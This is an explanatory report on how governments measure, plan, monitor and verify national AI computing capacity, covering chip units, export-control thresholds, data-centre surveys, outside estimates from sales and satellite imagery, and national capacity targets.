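# How governments plan, monitor and verify computing capacity for advanced AI

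## What AI computing capacity is and why governments plan it

AI computing capacity, or AI compute, is the processing power available to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Private companies pay for most of these data centres, but governments now care how many there are, where they are and who may use them. Many states want more capacity at home. The United States also limits what China can obtain, and some scientists want rules for the largest AI projects, with compliance that rival countries could check on one another's territory. All these policies require a way to state amounts of compute, and the available units are awkward to use.

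Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that people use "compute" to mean both hardware and the amount of calculation a task uses. Capacity means the hardware a country could calculate with, whether or not it is switched on.

### From a chip to a national total

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. These chips are far more effective for AI than general-purpose processors because most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of fast AI progress. Nvidia, the largest seller, groups its chips by generation. The Hopper generation includes the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024, and the Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, includes the B200 and B300. Each package contains a piece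 of silicon that does the arithmetic and, beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply the numbers.

A single chip is of little use for a large model. A standard server holds eight H100s. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, with one general-purpose processor for every two AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. Fast cables and switches join servers or racks into a cluster, a group of chips that can work together on one task. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

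A national total, found by adding up data centres, depends on whether it counts chips on a country's soil, chips its companies own or chips its companies use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on; they rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this remote access at roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip goes live between six weeks and six months after Nvidia books the sale.

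### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. The longest stage has traditionally been pre-training, which builds general knowledge. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, adapt the model for particular uses.

Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's request. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, required about 3 × 10²³ operations for training and 3 × 10¹¹ for a single inference, so it would take a trillion inferences to match the training run. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over its life the inference total can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude.

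Companies use the same computing fleet to develop models and to run them. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development, and that research and development took the larger share in 2024. Most of that 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Training is usually limited by how fast chips do arithmetic, while inference is more often limited by how fast memory delivers data, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic silicon as the H100 but more and better memory, so it is noticeably better at inference despite having the same rated arithmetic speed. A big training run also needs its chips in a closely linked cluster, whereas inference can run on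 separate copies of the model in separate places. A ministry that pays for a cluster to run public services therefore also gets some ability to train models, and how much depends largely on how the builders linked its chips.

### What the units measure and what they leave out

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed. Rules about models tend to use FLOP. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A FLOP total doesn't show how long the work took or how many chips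 did it, and developers do not all count the same work. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The usual unit for large machines is the exaflops, a billion billion operations per second. An exaflops figure means little without its number format, the number of bits the chip uses to store each value. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes a chip faster but usually less accurate. The choice of format can greatly change a strategic estimate. IFP calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain between 21 and 49 times as much AI compute made in 2026 as China, depending on whether one rates Blackwell chips at FP8 or FP4. IFP leaned towards FP8 because, at the end of 2025, it knew of no developer training large models in FP4 at scale.

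An H100-equivalent avoids some of this by fixing both the number format and the reference chip. Epoch AI takes the 8-bit speed on a chip's specification sheet and divides it by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The measure suits national totals because it can combine chips of different generations and makers. However, it leaves out memory and reliability. An H100 and an H200 both count as one, even though their memory differs. IFP reports that Huawei's chips run on software prone to malfunction, especially in larger clusters, so a Chinese fleet may do less useful work than the equivalent number of H100s.

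US export law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. Compute Law Blog gives the legal formula as twice the rate of multiply-accumulate steps times the bit length. The rate is doubled because each step includes a multiplication and an addition. *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, from Tom's Hardware, uses the example of AMD's MI325X, which performs 1,300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and so has a TPP of 20,800 (1,300 × 16). Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from getting a higher rating by halving its bits to double its speed. TPP doesn't account for memory, and the US government apparently recognized this. When it relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, it set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and a separate ceiling on memory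 bandwidth.

Grid operators and planning offices work in megawatts, and power is often the only figure that a company discloses. A power figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for a facility drawing 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its equipment. The chip generation matters more. Epoch AI's figures imply that a megawatt of equipment power runs about 690 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,200 H100s. For example, OpenAI's reported power rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a little over ninefold, while its computing power by Epoch AI's estimate rose about seventeenfold, so tracking only megawatts would have missed nearly half of the increase.

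### Converting one figure

Under US law, a data centre abroad needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, set this threshold in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

ChinaTalk equates 12 million TPP with roughly 760 H100s, and the arithmetic is correct. Multiplying the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second by 8 bits gives 15,832 TPP, close to the marketed figure of about 15,800 that AI 2027 cites. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758.

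The number of H100s a Blackwell chip is equivalent to depends on the version. Epoch AI counts a GB200, the version in the 72-chip racks, as 2.53 H100s. It also rates the GB200 as 10 percent faster than a standalone B200, which makes the B200 equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
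| B200, standalone | about 2.3 | about 36,400 | about 330 |
| GB200, in racks | 2.53 | about 40,100 | about 300 |

A separate estimate supports the B200 row. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of those H200s. This implies that one B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of one H200. However, both Blackwell rows are based on 8-bit ratings. A B300 runs three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, and FP4 has half the bit length, so the chip's TPP is 1.5 times as high at FP4. If regulators rate the chip at FP4, the number of B300s that fits under the threshold falls by about a third.

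A capacity of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 95 H100 servers drawing about 1.1 megawatts, or a little over four Blackwell racks drawing about 0.6 megawatts. Its peak speed is 1.5 exaflops at 8 bits, or 0.75 at 16. At full 8-bit speed, it would need just over two years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the Biden order. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could in theory do the same work in eight hours. No real fleet reaches its rated peak, and OpenAI's was never a single machine, but the comparison shows roughly how far a small cluster is from the frontier.

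### The buildout and what governments want from it

The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres will reach almost $1 trillion, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative capacity of AI chips above 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to 8 January 2026 and adds that the hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. The 12 million TPP threshold is about one part in 20,000 of that capacity, which has surely grown since.

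Governments plan computing capacity for several reasons. They want economic growth, since AI may raise productivity across medicine, industry and public services. They also want military and political strength. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and they fear repression and military dominance if authoritarian states get ahead. A third aim is independence from foreign suppliers who could cut them off. Governments also want to limit the risks of AI, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, some of which could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Pistillo and colleagues treat a model's training compute as a rough filter for deciding which systems to examine more closely.

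These aims conflict most visibly over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, cites the need to maintain American technological superiority but allows case-by-case approval of H200 exports to China. IFP had estimated a month earlier that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage in newly made compute from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Sales might slow China's own chip industry if American chips displaced Chinese ones. IFP thinks American chips would mostly add to China's total, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand and Beijing can reserve part of the market for domestic chips anyway. IFP's argument seems stronger as long as the shortage lasts.

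China faces a similar problem. Its regulators banned imports of two downgraded Nvidia chips, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, even though IFP expected Chinese output to reach only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Chinese buyers give up computing capacity now so that the country may depend less on foreign suppliers later.

Governments have to weigh safety against speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so any review that holds up construction costs money. They also believe that democracies make AI safer by building first, partly because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, puts more weight on the danger that the race itself could heighten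 tension between major powers. Whether building first makes AI safer depends largely on whether the leading country would use its lead to be careful, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

### Planning, monitoring and verification

Planning means deciding how much capacity should exist, where and for whom, and then arranging the chips, power and money. Monitoring means regularly collecting information about capacity and its use. Verification means checking whether a party's declarations are true and complete. People often confuse the three, but a government can be good at one and poor at another. For example, it might receive detailed monthly reports from every data centre but be unable to tell whether they are true.

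The January export rule includes some planning, monitoring and verification. For planning, it settles who gets a scarce product by limiting exports of a chip to China to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States and barring those exports from delaying American orders. For monitoring, the exporter must report how many units it has shipped at home and list certain remote users of the exported chips. For verification, an independent laboratory must test a sample that it picks from each shipment to confirm the performance the exporter declared. This verification is narrow because it can show that the chips in the shipment match the paperwork, but not that no other chips reached the buyer by another route. Ruling out other routes is the "complete" half of the definition, and it is much harder.

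Compute is easier to verify than most other parts of AI. In a brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that chips are physical, countable and hard to hide in large numbers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to prove anything to an outsider. The Board also warns of a trade-off with security, because a state that proves how much compute it has, or where it is, may give a rival information of military value.

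The work follows a rough order. Officials first count existing capacity, because they need a baseline to set a target. After setting the target, the government can build public machines, steer private construction and allocate scarce inputs. It also has to manage its dependence on the few companies that supply those inputs. Officials monitor capacity to learn whether the plan is working and who is using the chips. A government that also wants to cap capacity, alone or with other governments, must choose a limit, check the data centres that others have declared and look for undeclared ones.

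## Counting the capacity a country has

A government can estimate how much AI compute its country has by asking data-centre operators, working from chip makers' sales, or looking at the buildings. American and European officials mostly ask operators, and most of their questions are about electricity. The best public estimates of the chips themselves come from outside researchers, mainly Epoch AI, who piece them together from company accounts, satellite images and building permits. All of these methods leave large gaps, which matter to anyone setting a national target. The OECD wrote its 2023 blueprint for national compute plans to help governments set such targets.

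### Official surveys and compulsory reporting

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, began with voluntary pilot surveys. In March, the EIA (2026) asked 196 companies that run data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area about their energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and servers. The EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its legal clearance for the pilots required them to be voluntary. Warren's office (2026) pointed out that a participating company had to report on only one of its data centres. Such pilots can show whether the questions make sense, but nobody could add up the answers to get a national total.

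The EIA told the senators that a mandatory survey would follow. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, and invited comments until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would start in 2027 and cover buildings, or marked-off parts of buildings, that house servers, together with their cooling and backup power. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒, a Taiwanese news service, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

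The EIA survey's one-megawatt minimum is roughly the power of a cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold in US export law, so the survey could cover even quite small AI sites. But unless operators also report which chips they have, the EIA will know how much electricity a site uses but only roughly how much AI computing it can do.

The EIA has reason to go slowly. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, and it stopped after two of them sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The federal government is also collecting figures from utilities. A bill that Congress passed on 1 December requires the EIA to add computing sites to an existing form for electricity statistics, and federal regulators have approved a proposal under which utilities report customers above 50 megawatts to a register of large loads, 商傳媒 reports. Utilities have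 meters and little reason to hide a customer, but they only know about the power they deliver, so their figures could partly or wholly miss a data centre that runs on its own gas turbines.

Whether operators answer a survey depends a lot on what happens if they don't. When Texas surveyed data-centre companies about their water use, fewer than a third responded, according to Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. Later that year the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent out a survey of more than 250 questions for an audit, and 95 percent of projects answered. Governor Greg Abbott had paused approvals for large new data centres until the audit was complete, and ERCOT would report to his office any project that didn't respond, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

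The public will learn much less than the state. By 3 December only six of the more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers were partly worried about giving exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December.

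Texas also shows why planned capacity is a poor guide to real capacity. Texas Public Radio reports that by late July large users had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, about 90 percent of it for data centres. The total is more than five times the state's record demand. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, so most of the projects requesting power in Texas will probably never be built.

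Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to send figures on energy, water and waste heat to a European database every year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, so the scheme leaves out some of the capacity that a rival government would most like to know about. The scheme also doesn't count AI chips.

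China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total in exaflops, but it combines AI chips with general-purpose processors and supercomputers, so it can't show how many AI chips China has. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the official goal for 2025 as 300 exaflops in FP32, a 32-bit format, and reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large or hyperscale data centres in 2023. The total is also easy to convert wrongly. Dividing 300 exaflops by the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed, about 67 trillion operations per second, gives about 4.5 million H100s. Dividing by its 8-bit speed gives only about 150,000, because the number formats don't match.

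### Company accounts and chip sales

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing the company's quarterly revenue by rough chip prices reported by analysts and journalists. It then converts the result to H100-equivalents. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible prices and product mixes, and publishes the median and a 90 percent interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most intervals span roughly a factor of two, and the estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable.

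Other companies disclose less, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates their chip numbers from indirect evidence. Google doesn't publish how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has, but it buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that custom AI processors account for 65 to 70 percent of such revenue. To get the number of TPUs, the paper estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it starts with two data centres that together hold about 1.3 million, which it estimates is about half of all Trainium2 chips.

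Analysts' estimates of Huawei's chips for 2025 range from 200,000 (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm). You et al. use about 800,000, which they convert to between 450,000 and 620,000 H100-equivalents. That interval holds only if the estimate they chose is right. If the Commerce Department is right, Huawei's chips amount to at most about 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below the interval. You et al. think the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which is plausible because Huawei had relied on imported parts.

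A second dataset assigns the chips to owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this dataset starts with Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the 2025 figure to about 13 percent.

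Sales data can't show where a chip is or whether anyone has switched it on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The dataset also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China this way in 2024. Including them could raise China's known stock by up to about a tenth, but it would barely change the world total.

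### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI locates chips by looking for the data centres that house them. The *Methodology* for its data-centre dataset describes a search through news, social media, permits and images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers checked satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Rows of cooling fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, which can look similar from above.

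Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate the number and size of a unit's fans to the heat the unit can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power, which is the power available to the servers and networking. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the estimated cooling capacity was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

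Most sites are harder to estimate than Omaha. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so its estimates for new sites may well be less accurate. It thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

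Permits help because they show what the builder intends. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Many owners install enough backup to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less, so counting generators alone would now underestimate their power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

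This method misses some capacity. Many sites below 100 megawatts attract no news coverage, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside. Many governments don't put permits online. Even a perfect estimate of a site may not show who uses it, since rental deals are often secret. Outsiders can check Epoch AI's formulas but would find its image analysis harder to repeat, because Epoch AI doesn't publish the details of how it does it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis has a rival model, but only paying clients can see it.

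### How much compute has a known owner and address

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) combine Epoch AI's datasets to examine how much capacity could be hidden. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company. Epoch AI could place only 15 percent in identified data centres.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for sales up to the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents. China's share also fits H100-equivalents better than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 1.12 million, but You and colleagues estimate that Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Those chips had the computing power of only about 710,000 H100s, which leaves room in the 1.12 million for the Nvidia chips that China also bought. An inspector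 tracking individual chips would therefore be wrong to expect 20.2 million serial numbers.

The 15 percent is also out of date. It matches the data-centre dataset's coverage at launch, when 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites for September 2026. By 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 46 percent of operating AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, which is wide because nobody knows the world total well.

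The newest site data allow a rough guess at the world's total operating AI compute. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. They would have about 11 million H100-equivalents if they held only H100s, at 690 per megawatt, or about 19 million if they held only GB200s, at 1,200 per megawatt. If the sites account for 46 percent of the world's total, that total is between 24 and 41 million H100-equivalents. This range does not include the uncertainty in the 46 percent figure.

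### Counting a one-gigawatt site from its power and its chips

An official can use a data centre's power to estimate how much AI compute it has. Suppose a company announces a one-gigawatt data centre. If that figure covers the whole facility, the official first has to remove the overheads. In its data-centre dataset, Epoch AI usually does this by dividing by 1.2 when a company like Google or Amazon runs the site, and by 1.4 otherwise. Dividing by 1.2 leaves 833 megawatts for IT equipment.

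The official then has to guess which chip the site uses. Nvidia rates a GB200 at 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network, for a total of about 2,090 watts per chip. At that rate, 833 megawatts can run about 399,000 chips. Each is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the site has about 1.01 million H100-equivalents.

Now suppose the official learns that the site has a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the number You and colleagues estimated in January 2026 for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. About 1.5 Trainium2s match one H100, so the site has about 670,000 H100-equivalents. It still needs about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI now puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts per chip if all the chips are still Trainium2s. At that rate, a million chips would need 845 megawatts,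 or just over a gigawatt with overheads.

| Starting point | IT power | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW for the facility, GB200s, overhead 1.2 | 833 MW | 399,000 | 1.01 million |
| 1 GW for the facility, GB200s, overhead 1.4 | 714 MW | 342,000 | 0.87 million |
| 1 GW for IT alone, GB200s | 1,000 MW | 479,000 | 1.21 million |
| 1 GW for the facility, H100s, overhead 1.2 | 833 MW | 575,000 | 0.57 million |
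| One million Trainium2 chips | about 845 MW | 1,000,000 | 0.67 million |

The first and last rows differ by half because a GB200 does more arithmetic per watt than a Trainium2. Measuring the power more accurately wouldn't remove this difference. Even an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the first estimate between 0.72 and 1.41 million, still above the 0.67 million from counting the Trainium2 chips. Another source of error is what the company included in "one gigawatt", which can change the estimate for the same GB200s from 0.87 to 1.21 million.

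A data center with less power than another can still have more compute. Stargate Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power, a fifth less than New Carlisle, but its 1.02 million H100-equivalents give it about a quarter more compute. In an earlier edition of the dataset, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first in the world by power and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, first by compute. Colossus 2 has since grown and now ranks first on both.

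The gap is wider for Chinese chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt facility would have about 400,000. An analyst who measured a Chinese site's power correctly but assumed it used Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half.

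### Installed, powered and used capacity

Installed capacity is what all the chips in a data centre could do if they ran at once. Powered capacity is the part that has the electricity and cooling to run. Used capacity is the part doing work at a given time. Sales figures are higher than all of these because chips are sold some time before they start running.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use changes the world total a good deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to go online, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may book a sale before a cloud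 company receives the hardware, which would make the full delay longer.

A company's share of the world's compute depends on the total used. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million). That was about 9 percent of what chip makers had sold, 11 percent of a total of 16 million, or 15 percent of a total of 12 million. An official who divides operating chips by chips sold will understate every company's and country's share.

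Operating data centres don't use all their power capacity either. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. National electricity estimates depend heavily on this percentage. A paper in *Nature Sustainability* estimated that 403 large American data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*. The average site was 40 megawatts. If that figure is capacity, the sites would have used about 141 terawatt-hours running at full power all year, so the estimate implies that they averaged 58 percent. The paper's range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours comes from different assumptions about how heavily the sites were used. A survey that collected metered figures could replace those assumptions.

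That estimate also leaves out on-site power plants and smaller data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* puts the electricity use of all American data centres in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining, at about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4 percent of the country's total. Much of this went to ordinary computing, so the figure is a poor measure of AI computing.

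### National, public and private shares

The United States is far ahead in ownership of AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent of the total, to named American companies. Chinese companies owned between 5 and 6 percent, and the remaining 17 percent belonged to smaller and unknown owners, some of them American.

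*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset was located in the United States and 15 percent in China. China's share is nearly three times as large as in the ownership data from a year later. The difference can't be read as a fall over that year, because Pilz and colleagues added up the large machines they could find, while Epoch AI starts from all the leading chips that companies have sold. The sales data are the better guide to a country's world share, though they miss smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

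In a smaller country, one or two sites can determine the national total. DayOne's data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 473 megawatts of IT power in the earlier edition of Epoch AI's dataset, enough to rank fifth in the world. A count by location attributes all of it to Malaysia, regardless of who owns or rents the chips. Europe's share is less certain. *Compute Forecast*, part of the scenario *Europe 2031*, puts it at 5 percent, but this figure is best treated as a rough assumption.

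Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. Based on ownership data, the public share now appears to be even smaller. Any government machines outside China must be in the 17 percent of compute with no named owner, which also includes many private cloud companies. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, has about 44,500 AMD chips. Even if each chip equals an H100, they make up about 0.2 percent of the world total.

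Epoch AI puts all chips bought by mainland Chinese customers in a single category, so its data can't be used to separate publicly owned chips from privately owned ones.

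## Setting a national capacity target

Once officials have a rough count of the country's AI compute, they can ask how much it should have. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out three basic questions: how much compute the country has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. The OECD's experts thought that no country then had enough data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. Governments have since published targets, but in units that are hard to compare.

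### What a target should cover

The OECD groups the details of a national capacity target under capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity covers current and future supply and demand, including how much of today's hardware will become obsolete. Effectiveness means whether people can use the machines, which depends on skills, laws, cost and access rules. Resilience covers who owns the hardware and where it is, how fragile the supply chain is, and whether the electricity grid can carry the load.

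Most targets cover only capacity, usually as a single number. That number doesn't show whether a country plans to scale up, with a few large systems for the most complex models, or scale out, with many small ones for students and ordinary research. A hundred thousand chips count the same either way, but only a large cluster can train a leading model. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by helping universities install small clusters.

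In a survey for the blueprint, 44 percent of respondents named cost as the main barrier to getting AI compute, and only 13 percent named availability. The survey predates the current boom, but it suggests that a country could meet its capacity target while many researchers still can't afford to use the machines.

### Three ways to derive a number

The blueprint gives no formula for setting the target. A government can base it on forecast demand, a chosen share of world capacity, or how much computing its electricity supply and budget can support.

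Demand is easiest to forecast for training. A government that wants its researchers to be able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 13 exaflops of sustained computing, or about 16,000 H100s, assuming the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed. Demand for inference is much harder to forecast because nobody knows how many people will use AI in 2030 or how much computing each request will take. Waiting lists are a poor guide to demand because researchers who get free compute will always ask for more, and the developers who requested 474 gigawatts of power in Texas will probably build only a fraction of that capacity.

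The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) forecasts that Britain will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its data-centre capacity in 2025. The roadmap doesn't show the calculation, and it says demand could be significantly higher if AI advances faster.

A target set as a share of world capacity is simple to state, but the amount of computing it requires depends on what everyone else builds. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the world total grows by half every year, a country that wants 3 percent of it at the end of 2030 needs about 4.6 million. If the total doubles every year, the country needs 19 million. Rankings have the same problem. The British government expects its new supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, to have enough capacity for the top five "of today", meaning 2025, but other countries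 will have built machines by 2027. Ministers also need to know what a ranking measures. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups economies by the AI compute that public cloud providers offer within them, which differs from the compute that their companies own.

The most practical way to set a capacity target is to base it on the power and money available. A 500-megawatt site could run about 500,000 H100-equivalents if it used Nvidia's GB200s and its total power use was a fifth more than that of its computing equipment. Britain plans to spend a little over £1 billion to raise its public AI compute from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, or about £2.5 million per added AI exaflop. Annual spending is due to rise to more than £300 million in 2029, so the plan depends partly on the price of chips that are not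 yet on sale.

The British public target almost certainly came from the budget. Its twentyfold increase bears little relation to the same roadmap's prediction that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000 times by the end of the decade. Setting a target this way is acceptable, but meeting it would not show that researchers have the compute they need. A sensible planner would calculate all three numbers and worry if they were far apart. A separate feasibility test shows whether the inputs will exist in time.

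### What Britain, China and the EU are aiming for

| Target | Starting point | Goal | Who has to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public research compute | 21 AI exaflops (2025) | 420 by 2030 | Government, with private suppliers |
| UK AI-capable data centres | about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds (2025) | at least 6 GW by 2030, as a forecast of need | Mostly private companies |
| China, all AI compute | 1,590 exaflops (2025) | 9,800 by 2030 | Telecoms and internet companies, local governments |
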